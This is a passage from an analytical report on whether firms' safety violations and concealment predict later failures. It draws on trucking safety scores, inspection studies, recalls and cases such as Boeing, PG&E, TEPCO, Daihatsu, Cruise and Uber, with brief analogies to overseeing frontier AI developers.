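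FMCSA overstated this result in public. According to Transport Topics' *Study Confirms CSA's Effectiveness at Identifying Crash-Prone Carriers, FMCSA Says*, the agency announced that flagged carriers had more than double the national average crash rate. It made a similar claim in *Limitations and Uses of Safety Measurement System Data* (2015), a report to Congress. In the test, flagged carriers crashed about 1.4 times as often as the national average of 3.43 crashes per 100 vehicles. Only a smaller group that FMCSA calls high risk, whose scores were very bad or bad in several categories, had more than double the average rate, at 7.33.

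Still, the score clearly predicts crashes to some extent. Carriers with a flag in one category had 4.26 crashes per 100 vehicles, those with two flags had 5.77, and those with five or more had 7.17. Flagged carriers also had higher crash rates than unflagged carriers of similar size. The rate was 137% higher among carriers with five or fewer vehicles and 60% higher among those with more than 500.

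Some categories predicted crashes much better than others:

| Category in which the carrier had a flag | Later crashes per 100 vehicles | Compared with the national average |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe driving | 6.62 | +93% |
| Past crashes | 6.34 | +85% |
| Hours of service | 6.26 | +83% |
| Vehicle maintenance | 5.65 | +65% |
| Drugs and alcohol | 4.61 | +34% |
| Hazardous materials | 4.49 | +31% |
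| Driver fitness | 3.11 | −9% |

Unsafe driving predicted future crashes slightly better than past crashes did. When FMCSA left out the crash category, the firms flagged in the remaining categories had 4.75 crashes per 100 vehicles, almost the same as when it was included. A compliance record can therefore be useful even for firms that haven't yet had an accident.

Driver fitness violations are the closest to pure paperwork of any category, and carriers flagged for them crashed slightly less than average. But the National Academies point out that flagged carriers crashed more than average among those that haul for hire, mostly with tractor-trailers and other combination vehicles. They had 7.21 crashes per 100 vehicles, compared with an average of 5.20 for carriers that mostly run combination vehicles. The overall figure includes many carriers that make short trips, which are less likely to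 end in a serious crash. Comparing firms without accounting for the work they do can therefore hide a link between violations and accidents.

Most violations don't cause crashes directly. The National Academies give the example of a truck with a minor light out. The light may never cause a crash, but a company that doesn't replace bulbs may not maintain its brakes either. The shared-culture explanation applies here too, with carelessness in place of dishonesty.

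The exact size of these differences is uncertain. Inspectors choose which trucks to stop, and their choices may distort the scores. FMCSA also sent about 41,000 warning letters in fiscal year 2011, during Volpe's follow-up period. If the letters worked, some flagged carriers had fewer crashes than they would have otherwise, so the test understates how well the score predicts crashes. FMCSA estimated that the letters prevented 4,232 crashes that year, but the National Academies note that carriers with an unusually bad spell tend to improve anyway (regression to the mean).

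### Why the score fails for individual carriers

Two days before FMCSA announced Volpe's results, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, published a much less favorable assessment, *Federal Motor Carrier Safety* (2014). GAO recalculated FMCSA's scores for 314,757 carriers from two years of data and followed the carriers for 18 months. The 7,201 carriers in the high-risk group had 8.38 crashes per 100 vehicles, about two and a half times the average for all carriers in the study. Yet only 39% of them crashed, and the group accounted for only 10.5% of crashes.

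Most of this follows from how rare crashes are. The next table shows a carrier's chance of having at least one crash in 18 months, if crashes happen at random at the rates GAO found.

| Vehicles | Average carrier | High-risk carrier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 8% |
| 5 | 16% | 34% |
| 20 | 49% | 81% |
| 100 | 97% | more than 99.9% |

High-risk owner-drivers are more than twice as likely to crash as average ones, but 92 out of 100 of them will have no crash in the period. Nearly every carrier with 100 vehicles has a crash, whether careful or not. A forecast of whether a carrier will have a crash therefore depends more on the size of its fleet than on its score, even when the score measures risk accurately.

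The scores are also less accurate for small carriers, because chance has a larger effect on a short record. One extra violation raises the violation rate of a carrier with five inspections 20 times as much as that of a carrier with 100. Among carriers that received an unsafe driving score, GAO found that 96% of those with one vehicle were over the threshold for intervention, compared with about 11% of those with 101 to 500 vehicles. FMCSA replied that it scores small carriers only after they have had several violations, so most of those with scores have bad ones. That is reasonable, but it also means that one more violation can move an owner-driver from having no score to being a priority for intervention.

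Individual violations were even less informative. GAO examined about 750 regulations and found that fewer than 1% of carriers had broken 593 of them. Violations of only 13 regulations had some association with crashes in at least half of GAO's tests, and only two had a substantial and reliable association in all of them. FMCSA gets around this by combining many rare violations into categories.

GAO tried requiring at least 20 inspections or 20 vehicles before giving a carrier a score. Under this rule, 67% of the high-risk carriers went on to crash, and they accounted for 19% of all crashes. The group's crash rate, however, was 8.25 per 100 vehicles, slightly lower than before. GAO's totals imply that carriers in this group averaged about 46 vehicles, compared with 21 in the original group, so a larger share of them would have crashed even if the score were no more accurate.

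FMCSA objected that the rule would leave about 90% of carriers out of its enforcement priorities. It also said it was "incorrect and irresponsible" to assume that a carrier with no crashes during a limited period poses no risk. FMCSA is right about that, since someone who drives home drunk and arrives safely has still taken a serious risk. But GAO had a point about staff time, because an agency with a limited number of investigators may prevent more crashes by visiting a dangerous carrier with 50 trucks than by visiting an equally dangerous one with a single truck.

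The two sides agree more about individual prediction than their reports suggest. FMCSA (2015) wrote in conference slides that the score is "not designed nor intended to predict an individual company's crashes in the future". The agency uses it to find groups of carriers that behave like carriers that crash. The score is good enough for deciding who gets a warning letter, which does little harm if it goes to a safe company. Shutting a carrier down needs much better evidence, and according to GAO, FMCSA can currently declare a carrier unfit only after an on-site inspection.

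Other organizations used the scores less carefully, despite FMCSA's warning not to judge a carrier's safety by its score alone. The Defense Department wrote the scores into its criteria for choosing companies to carry hazardous munitions, and insurers and shippers also consulted them. Under a law passed in 2015, FMCSA removed freight carriers' percentile scores from its public website.

Minor failures at frontier AI developers, such as a model giving harmful advice, may happen often enough for an overseer to compare rates between developers, as with accidents in large fleets. Catastrophes are too rare for that, as accidents are for a single owner-driver. Even if a score correctly identified the riskiest developer, that developer would usually have no catastrophe, so a year without one would not show whether the score was wrong.

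### Attempts to improve the score

In 2017, the National Academies recommended that FMCSA develop a score based on item response theory, a statistical method used in many standardized exams. Examiners use it to estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each student together, so that a correct answer to a hard question counts for more. In the trucking version, violations replace questions, and the carrier's safety culture replaces ability. FMCSA would then estimate from the data how much each violation reveals about safety culture, instead of choosing the weights itself.

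FMCSA developed such a model but decided against it, saying in *Enhanced Carrier Safety Measurement System (SMS)* (2024) that it was too complex and did not accurately identify carriers for intervention. Few groups commented, and most of them agreed, including the American Trucking Associations, which stressed that drivers and carriers need a score they can understand. The Truck Safety Coalition disagreed and wanted FMCSA to run the model alongside the existing score.

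The agency announced simpler changes instead. It would combine 959 violations into 116 groups, replace the ten-point severity scale with weights of 1 and 2, and in most categories score only carriers with a violation in the past 12 months. In its tests, carriers flagged under the new method had 7.77 crashes per 100 vehicles, compared with 5.00 nationally. Their crash rate was 10% higher than that of carriers flagged under the old method.

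While testing the new weights, FMCSA found that knowing a violation had occurred was more useful than giving it a finely graded weight. Careless carriers tend to have many violations of all kinds, so a long list of minor ones can be more informative than a single serious one. Trucking groups complained that scores depend partly on where a company drives, because some states enforce the rules more strictly. FMCSA tested an adjustment for this and concluded that it would not help identify high-risk carriers.

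The changes have been slow to arrive. FMCSA's *Safety Measurement System (SMS) Methodology* (2026), revised that June, still describes the old seven categories and peer groups, and FleetOwner's *Trucking rulemakings to watch in 2026* describes the overhaul as pending.

### Undetected violations at nuclear plants

All of these scores rely on violations that inspectors noticed. In *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (1989), the economist Jonathan Feinstein tried to account for the ones they missed. He used Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspection records to jointly estimate how likely a plant was to be breaking the rules and how likely the inspector was to notice.

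Researchers can estimate how many violations go unrecorded by comparing inspectors who visit similar plants. Suppose one inspector finds violations on 60% of visits and another on 30%, though their plants are equally well run. The second inspector must be missing at least half of the violations. Once researchers know how much each inspector tends to miss, they can estimate how many violations a plant probably had, even if its file shows none.

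Feinstein found that inspectors differed considerably in how many violations they detected, and that undetected violations were associated with abnormal occurrences, the industry's term for unplanned events related to safety. The link between violations and failures may therefore be stronger than it appears in official records, since some firms have clean records only because their inspectors were lenient. However, his estimates depend on an accurate model of how inspectors work, because he could not observe the undetected violations directly.

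### Injuries at work

Even a modest forecast can be valuable if it helps an agency decide where to send its inspectors. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) measured this value in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, a study of an Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) program. The program targeted workplaces with high injury rates and assigned some inspections at random, so the researchers could compare inspected workplaces with similar ones that, by chance, were not inspected. Neither the trucking nor the device studies could make this comparison.

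Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9%. Johnson and colleagues then used machine learning to estimate that OSHA could have prevented more than twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where inspections would reduce injuries the most. Inspecting the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have prevented nearly as many.

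The two lists needn't match, because an inspector may not be able to easily improve a dangerous workplace. They gave similar results, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use forecasts to direct oversight. But the program selected workplaces mainly on their safety records, so the results are weaker evidence for the value of past violations. OSHA also got the injury figures from employers, who could avoid an inspection by leaving injuries out.

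### When firms learn from recalls

If firms learn from their failures, a bad record can precede an improvement. *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents* (Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert, 2013) followed 27 carmakers from 1995 to 2011 and found that larger recalls led to fewer recalls and injuries later, partly because the cars became more reliable. Regression to the mean could produce a similar pattern, since a company's worst year will probably be followed by a better one, but the improvement in reliability suggests that at least some of the learning was real.

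This doesn't contradict the trucking results, because a carmaker can improve after every recall and still make worse cars than its competitors. Raghunandan's findings didn't contradict Kedia's for the same reason.

Whether a recall was voluntary also matters. In *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning* (2004), Haunschild and Rhee found that carmakers selling in the United States between 1966 and 1999 learned more from voluntary recalls than from those the government forced on them, as measured by how many forced recalls they had later. Companies seem to have examined the underlying problem less deeply when a recall was forced. A score that only counted recalls would rank a carmaker that voluntarily recalled three models below one that was forced to recall two.

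## Does hiding information predict failure better than ordinary violations do?

The trucking scores and the FDA's inspection results count violations without separating firms that hid something from firms that merely broke a rule. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two groups' later failure rates. The closest evidence is one large study of late reports about medical devices and a few cases in which a company deceived someone and its product failed.

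### Late reports about medical devices

An American manufacturer normally has 30 days to tell the FDA after learning that one of its devices has malfunctioned, or may have contributed to a death or serious injury. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) measured how often manufacturers missed that deadline. It covered about 4.4 million reports that 3,028 manufacturers filed between September 2019 and December 2022. For each report, it compared the date the manufacturer said it had learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report.

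Manufacturers filed 71% of the reports on time, 4.5% between 31 and 180 days after learning of the event, and 9.1% later than that. The other 15.5% had a missing or impossible date. BMJ Group's press release, *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, says over 1.2 million reports missed the deadline, but more than half of those had no valid date, and some of them may have been on time. About 600,000 reports, or 13.5%, were definitely late.

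About 7% of death reports were definitely late, compared with 13% of injury reports and 14% of malfunction reports. We would expect the opposite pattern if manufacturers mainly delayed the reports that would hurt them most. But manufacturers often file deaths as injuries or malfunctions, as MedTech Dive notes in its account of the study, so the death figure may be too low. Among reports with valid dates, lateness rose with the danger of the device, from 6.9% of reports about low-risk devices to 22.4% of those about high-risk ones.

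Schneider (2025) reports in *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* that three manufacturers, Becton Dickinson (BD), Medtronic and Dentsply, filed 54.8% of the late reports. This does not show that their devices fail more often, or even that the firms are late unusually often, because a company that files a great many reports will have many late ones even if its rate of lateness is ordinary. The researchers could not identify harm caused by late reporting or establish why manufacturers were late. Everhart told Schneider that nobody had studied late reporting by device makers before, and no test of whether late reporters have more failures seems to have appeared since.

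Lateness is also a poor measure of dishonesty. BD told MedTech Dive that its late reports came from a review of two million old service records after a March 2020 inspection, not from customer complaints it had held back. That is the company's own account, but it points to a flaw in the measure. Only reports that arrive can be counted as late, so a manufacturer that finds old problems in its files and reports them will look worse than one that never reports them.

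One glucose monitor accounted for 7% of the late reports, and the manufacturer filed every one of them in the month it recalled the device. This is the closest the study comes to linking late reports with a failed product. The company may have withheld the reports until the recall forced it to file them, or the recall may have prompted staff to search the files. Either way, outsiders could not have used the reports to predict the recall, because they learned of them only when it happened.

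### Boeing and the 737 MAX crashes

The Boeing case provides two separate tests, because the company deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before two fatal crashes and then had another serious failure after the deception had become public.

Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to need only a few hours of training on a computer or tablet before flying its new 737 MAX. If the FAA had required training in a full-flight simulator, the plane would have been less attractive to airlines. Boeing put the cost of simulator training at $243.6 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, the 2021 settlement that suspended a fraud charge against the company.

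The deception concerned MCAS, flight-control software that automatically pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing first designed MCAS to act only in a sharp, high-speed turn that airliners don't make in normal service, and described it that way to the FAA group that sets pilot training. Boeing later extended MCAS to nearly the whole speed range, including takeoff and landing. It told the FAA staff who check whether a plane is airworthy about this change, but not the group that sets training.

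In November 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX noticed the change in a simulator. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)", according to the facts attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025). Until then it was an honest mistake, but it became concealment because neither man corrected it. Boeing has admitted that the two men withheld the information intentionally.

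MAX planes crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court that heard a petition from the victims' families, attributed the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with the new plane. Investigators also faulted the design, in which a single bad sensor could trigger MCAS. The concealment kept information about MCAS out of pilots' training, so it contributed fairly directly to the crashes.

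But nobody outside Boeing knew about it in time. In 2016, an overseer could have found a 1989 conviction over confidential military documents, a 2006 settlement over procurement fraud, and a 2015 settlement with the FAA over safety and quality. That is not much to base a forecast on for a company of Boeing's age and size.

### Boeing and the door plug

Boeing had publicly admitted the fraud by January 2021. On January 5, 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX 9 soon after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the four bolts meant to hold the panel were missing. According to the NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel for a repair without creating the required record. Because there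 was no record, nobody inspected the panel after it was closed.

This case is a fairer test of prediction, since anyone could have read about the fraud beforehand. Whether the fraud should have worried people about Boeing's factories depends on how far the dishonesty had spread. In 2021, prosecutors blamed two technical pilots and found that the misconduct was neither pervasive nor assisted by senior management. On that view, the fraud was evidence about one small team that had nothing to do with installing bolts.

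In May 2024, prosecutors declared that Boeing had breached the settlement by failing to extend its anti-fraud program to manufacturing. In an explanation published a year later, the U.S. Department of Justice said that executives had prioritized keeping planes moving through the factory over reducing work done out of sequence, and that employees at a 787 factory had falsely marked work as complete. These are the prosecutors' conclusions, not admissions by Boeing, and they do not mention the door plug. The false marks look more like poor training than deceit, because the employees didn't understand the rules and Boeing reported the problem to prosecutors itself.

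Boeing's ordinary violations gave a much more specific warning than the MCAS fraud did. Since 2019, the FAA had taken numerous actions against the company over its handling of removed parts, the process that failed in the door plug accident. The NTSB's chairwoman said the deficiencies "should have been evident to Boeing and to the FAA". An inspector who had read only the file on removed parts would have known where to look, while one who knew only about the fraud would have had a general reason for suspicion and might have started with pilot training.

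Supervision after the fraud also focused on the wrong problem. Boeing had to report to prosecutors on its compliance program, but the prosecutors decided against an independent monitor. The company introduced new rules and training for employees who deal with regulators. This was a sensible response to the MCAS deception but did little to improve manufacturing. The NTSB found that the FAA had been ineffective in making Boeing fix its repeated problems with removed parts. The FAA told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that it had "fundamentally changed" its oversight since the door plug accident, so the closer supervision came after the second failure.

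The case ended without a conviction. The *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas dismissed the charge at prosecutors' request, although the judge thought their new agreement did too little for passenger safety. He objected in particular that Boeing could choose its own compliance consultant. He also noted that a jury had acquitted one of the technical pilots, whose main defense was that he was a scapegoat for a wider failure of Boeing's culture. If the pilot was right, the fraud was better evidence about the factories than prosecutors had supposed in 2021. *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit turned down the families' petitions in March 2026 and refused to rehear them in May.

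### PG&E

In September 2010, a gas pipeline belonging to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), California's largest utility, exploded in San Bruno and killed eight people. PG&E gave investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board a policy under which it had not treated many of its oldest urban pipelines as high risk. It then tried to withdraw the document, writing that it was an unapproved draft sent in error, but PG&E had followed the policy from 2009 until April 2011. In August 2016, a jury convicted the company of obstructing the investigation and of five pipeline safety violations, and acquitted it of six others, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *PG&E Found Guilty Of Obstruction Of An Agency Proceeding And Multiple Violations*.

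On November 8, 2018, a worn hook snapped on a nearly century-old PG&E transmission tower. The loose cable sparked the Camp Fire, which destroyed most of the town of Paradise. KQED (2019) reported that state investigators blamed years of inadequate inspection and maintenance. PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of manslaughter. According to KPBS, the district attorney left out one more death because he could not prove the company caused it.

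The conviction had been public for more than two years when the second disaster happened. The two disasters look alike, even though one involved gas and the other electricity, because both times PG&E had failed to find out how dangerous its old equipment was. The five ordinary violations already covered this kind of failure, since they concerned poor pipeline records and a failure to assess known threats. A reader of the verdict would therefore have had almost the same warning without the obstruction count.

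PG&E was also under much closer supervision than Boeing. The court imposed five years of probation and an outside monitor, and it ordered a compliance program. But the U.S. Department of Justice's *PG&E Ordered To Develop Compliance And Ethics Program* explains that the program was meant to prevent crimes involving gas pipelines. A list of disasters would not show any improvement it made in pipeline safety.

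Judge William Alsup, who later supervised the probation, called it a failure in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Final Comments of District Court upon Expiration of PG&E's Probation* (2022). By his count, PG&E started at least 31 wildfires during the five-year probation, killing 113 people. He blamed decades of neglected tree clearance, the outsourcing of that work, and a culture of keeping the power on. PG&E blamed climate change, drought and bark beetles, and Alsup accepted that these had made the fires worse.

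Alsup also described a continuing lack of candor. On the day the Dixie Fire began in 2021, a PG&E worker twice told his dispatcher by radio that a fallen tree had started it. Nine weeks later he testified that the cause might have been lightning, although the skies had been clear for at least a week. Alsup wrote that such evasion had happened "time and again". This is decent evidence that evasiveness and neglect can persist together in one company, but weaker evidence that the evasiveness caused the fires, because PG&E had left the trees uncut for decades before it wrote to the NTSB.

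### TEPCO and Philips

In 2002, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) admitted falsifying inspection records at its nuclear plants. Some of the records hid cracks in the core shroud, a steel cylinder around the reactor core. A former inspector for General Electric had alerted the Japanese government two years earlier. TEPCO's chairman and president resigned, and by April 2003 the company had shut down all 17 of its reactors for checks. In March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down.

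The hidden cracks played no known part in the disaster, but a tsunami estimate mattered far more. In 2008, TEPCO staff had calculated that a tsunami could reach about 15.7 meters at the site, well above the plant's defenses, but the company did not give the regulator that figure until four days before the disaster. TEPCO's managers considered the estimate too speculative to act on, and Japanese courts have acquitted its former executives of criminal negligence. Investigators for the Japanese parliament nevertheless concluded in 2012 that the accident was man-made and blamed both the company and its regulators.

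The 2002 scandal exposed a company that was slow to share bad news. Japan responded by tightening its inspection rules, which made hidden cracks less likely but did not lead anyone to examine the sea wall more closely.

Philips is a weaker case, because the claim of concealment rests mainly on journalism. In 2021, the company recalled more than 15 million sleep apnea machines and ventilators because foam inside them was breaking down. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette and ProPublica later found that Philips had accumulated thousands of reports of problems before it notified the FDA, according to MedTech Dive. Philips has said that it assessed each complaint as it came in. If Philips knowingly held the reports back, the delay kept defective machines in use for longer. But the public learned of the reports only after the recall, so people could not have used them to predict it.

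### Daihatsu

Daihatsu, a small-car maker owned by Toyota, shows that a company can be very dishonest while its products have few known defects. In December 2023, an outside committee reported that the company had cheated on safety certification, in some cases as far back as 1989. It found 174 irregularities affecting 64 models, including some that Daihatsu built for other brands. In some crash tests, engineers had set off the airbags with a timer instead of the car's sensors.

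Daihatsu stopped shipping all its models, and Japan's transport ministry retested them. The ministry revoked its approval of three small trucks because of how serious the cheating was, but by April 2024 it had lifted its bans on shipments. The affair seems to have exposed one safety defect serious enough for a recall. Daihatsu recalled about 320,000 cars of two models because their doors might not unlock after a side collision, which could slow a rescue.

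The 174 irregularities led to only one recall, though honest testing should have caught that defect. The committee blamed very tight development schedules that left no room for a failed test. Engineers seem to have faked many results because they lacked the time to get real ones, and most of the cars would have passed anyway. The technical pilots at Boeing, by contrast, were hiding a specific fact they knew mattered to the regulator.

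An overseer who catches a firm falsifying a test should find out whether the firm was hiding a bad result or had no result at all. A bad result is direct evidence of danger. If there was no result, the overseer has lost a reason for confidence and should have the test run.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Was the concealment public before the failure? | Did the two share a cause? | Did closer supervision come in between? |
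|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing: 737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019 | No | Yes, since pilots lacked training on the system Boeing had misdescribed | No |
| Boeing: door plug, 2024 | Yes, for three years | Disputed | Some, but without an independent monitor and not focused on factories |
| PG&E: Camp Fire, 2018 | Yes, for two years | Partly, but the safety violations resemble the fire more than the obstruction does | Yes, with a monitor, but aimed at gas pipelines |
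| TEPCO: Fukushima, 2011 | Yes for the cracks, no for the tsunami estimate | Not the cracks; the unreported estimate bears directly on the disaster | Yes, but aimed at inspections |
| Philips: recall, 2021 | No | Yes, if the allegation is true | No |
| Daihatsu: recall, 2024 | Yes, briefly | Yes, since the faked tests had hidden the door defect | Yes, with government retests |

Before the disasters, the publicly known concealment was about something other than what later failed, and the concealment most closely related to the failure was still secret. This is partly because regulators usually make a company fix a defect once it admits hiding it, so the next failure has to have a different cause. At Daihatsu, for example, the cheating came out, the government retested the cars, and the recall may have prevented an accident that would have put the company higher on lists like this one.

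A known deception in a company's candor record can suggest that the company is hiding other things, but it rarely shows what they are. In the door plug and Camp Fire cases, the ordinary violations were a better guide to which part of the business was in trouble.

### Why these cases cannot give a rate

Apart from Daihatsu, these companies are on the list because something terrible or very expensive happened to their products. To estimate how often concealment leads to failure, we would also need to count the companies that hid something and had no disaster, and few people remember those. In 2007, for example, Hokuriku Electric admitted that it had concealed an uncontrolled nuclear reaction at its Shika plant for eight years. The plant has had no catastrophe since, so the company seldom appears beside TEPCO in discussions of corporate dishonesty.

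Disasters also expose earlier concealment. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 companies are hiding something, and that 5% of companies have a disaster, whether or not they are hiding anything. Ten concealers and 40 other companies will then have one. Investigators search the files after each disaster and catch nine of the ten concealers. Only one in ten of the other concealers is caught, which adds 19. Of the 28 known concealers, nine (32%) had a disaster, compared with 41 of the remaining 972 companies (4%). Known concealers therefore appear almost eight times as likely to have a disaster, even though concealment has no effect on the risk in this example.

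A test of whether concealment predicts failure should count only concealment that was public before the failure. This excludes the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the Philips case, and leaves very few cases.

Boeing, PG&E and TEPCO are also huge companies that have operated for decades, so we would expect some of them to have both a scandal and a disaster even if the two were unrelated, just as nearly every trucking company with 100 vehicles has a crash.

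Hindsight also makes a shared cause too easy to find, because words such as "culture" and "pressure" can connect almost any two failures in a large organization. A fairer method would be to have people read about the concealment, without knowing what happened next, and predict which part of the business would fail.

### The study that could answer the question

A researcher could take one industry and list every company that regulators caught concealing something over, say, ten years. The researcher would match each with a company of similar size in the same business that committed similar violations in the same year but did not hide them, then compare the two groups' failures over the five years after the violations became public. Ball and colleagues' method for device recalls would work here because it compares companies that were all at risk at the same moment.

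Matching the two groups on ordinary violations matters most, because otherwise the study would only show again that rule-breakers have more accidents. Even with matching, some companies in the comparison group would have hidden information without being caught, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

The researcher needs to count failures caused by the hidden defect separately, to distinguish the direct effect of delayed repairs from the effects of a bad culture or weak management.

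The researcher would also have to record how closely regulators watched each company afterward. Extra supervision may prevent failures, which would make companies that hid information look safer, but it may also uncover minor failures that would otherwise go unnoticed. Deaths and serious crashes are better outcomes to count than recalls because a company has less control over whether they become known.

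If 10% of ordinary violators and 20% of concealers have a serious failure within five years, a study needs about 200 companies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If the figures are 1% and 2%, it needs about 2,300 in each group. Few industries have that many known concealers, so the study would have to count fairly common failures.

An easier first test is already possible with medical devices. *Data and Code for "Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers"* (Everhart, 2025) contains the files needed to reproduce the late-reporting results. Researchers could calculate each manufacturer's rate of late reports in 2019 and 2020 and test whether it predicts recalls from 2021 onward. They would need to exclude reports that arrived in a batch with a recall, and the test would measure the effect of disclosure violations, only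 some of which are concealment.

Trucking may be a better place to test this. Federal rules treat falsifying a driver's log as a separate violation from driving too many hours, and roadside inspectors record many of both. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration could use data it already holds to compare crashes at carriers whose drivers lied about their hours with crashes at carriers whose drivers exceeded the limits but logged their hours honestly.

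## What do the driverless-car companies show?

Driverless cars are the closest thing frontier AI has to a precedent. The product is an AI system that its maker can't test in every situation, a few well-funded companies are competing to sell it, and regulators get most of their information from those companies. But these companies have had to report crashes for years. When a company also publishes how far its cars have driven, anyone can calculate its rate of injury crashes per mile.

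### What the companies have to report

Since June 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. The rule covers both driverless cars, such as Waymo's, and driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes while a human driver supervises. A company must report a driver-assistance crash if the system was on within 30 seconds of the impact and either someone was hurt or killed or a vehicle needed towing (Lambert, *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, 2026).

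NHTSA's *Consent Order* with the driverless-car company Cruise sets out the crash-reporting duties as they stood in 2023. A company had to report a crash within one day of learning of it and file an update on the tenth day. Each report had to include a written account of what happened before, during and after the crash.

NHTSA doesn't ask how many miles the cars drive, though. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal urged the agency to start. Without mileage, nobody can tell whether a company with many crashes has dangerous cars or just a lot of them. Outsiders often have to get the mileage from the company, so even the crash rate depends partly on the company's candor.

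### Cruise

At about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. Almost immediately, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Exponent, an engineering firm that analyzed the crash for Cruise, concluded that a human driver probably couldn't have avoided hitting her either, but an attentive one would not have driven on. The car's software had classified the collision as a side impact, which called for pulling over instead of an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but because of a map error, the software didn't recognize that lane as a place to stop.

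At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise engineer told colleagues in a company chat that the car had moved with the woman underneath it. More than 100 employees knew this before Cruise began briefing officials that day. The law firm Quinn Emanuel later investigated the briefings for Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors (GM), and Cruise filed the firm's report with a state regulator (Cruise, 2024).

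Quinn Emanuel found that nobody from Cruise had mentioned the dragging to NHTSA or to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. Cruise employees had planned to play a 45-second video and let officials ask questions. A bad internet connection probably kept the officials from seeing all of it, and when the video froze, the employees did not explain what was missing.

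The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives a different account. It says the video the DMV saw ended when the car first stopped, and that the DMV learned about the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel could not establish for certain which video Cruise had shown. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that same day, but the DMV did not get a copy until October 13.

The written reports are harder to excuse, because Cruise left the dragging out of both its one-day and its ten-day report to NHTSA and first described it in an update on November 3. Cruise also showed reporters a video that ended before its car hit the woman, and kept doing so after it had the full version. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (2024) that Cruise misled the public and at some point began doing so intentionally.

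The DMV suspended Cruise's permit on October 24, citing both the danger of the cars and misrepresentation of safety information. Three penalties followed:

- Cruise paid $112,500 to settle with the California Public Utilities Commission, which had accused it of covering up the incident, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.
- In September 2024 it settled with NHTSA over the incomplete reports for $1.5 million.
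- In November 2024 it admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. It paid a $500,000 fine, and prosecutors agreed to put the case on hold for three years, as the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

The admission conflicts with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion, ten months earlier, that the evidence did not show an intent to mislead regulators. The admission deserves more weight because it was against Cruise's interest. Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and GM, and it did not interview the regulators. Still, Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video before it filed the false report, which is some evidence that it was not trying to hide what happened.

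### Did Cruise's earlier record give any warning?

Cruise's deception about the crash could not have helped anyone predict it, because the deception came afterward. The question is whether Cruise had lacked candor before the crash.

As part of its settlement with NHTSA, Cruise reviewed its other crash reports and added missing details to four of them. All four were about low-speed crashes without severe injuries, and their serial numbers suggest that Cruise first filed them before October 2023. An outsider could not have known that the reports were incomplete without seeing Cruise's own data.

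The public safety record was mixed. KQED reported a handful of crashes in the months before the suspension. According to the *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), San Francisco had asked for safety requirements before the state let the companies expand. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, the DMV had Cruise halve its fleet. But Cruise said its cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. Nothing in this record indicated what a car would do if someone were trapped underneath it.

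The omission may have mattered more after the crash, because Cruise's driverless cars stayed on San Francisco's streets for another three weeks with the same fault. The company later fixed it in a recall of 950 vehicles. The DMV said the omission had hindered its ability to judge whether the cars were safe. But NHTSA had the full video from the first day and did not open its investigation until October 16, so candor alone might not have taken the cars off the road much sooner.

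Nobody will find out whether Cruise's dishonesty would have predicted further failures, because GM stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, before Cruise had resumed driverless service.

### Uber

Uber's warning signs did come first. In December 2016, it began offering rides in self-driving cars in San Francisco without the state permit for testing them. A permit would have required Uber to report crashes and how often human operators had to take over. Uber argued that it didn't need one because a car with an operator monitoring it from behind the wheel was not autonomous under California law.

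On the first day, one of the cars ran a red light. Uber blamed the operator, but The New York Times later reported, citing internal documents, that the software had been driving. California revoked the registrations of Uber's 16 cars within a week, and Uber moved the cars to Arizona, which required neither a permit nor such reports. The company obtained a California permit the following March.

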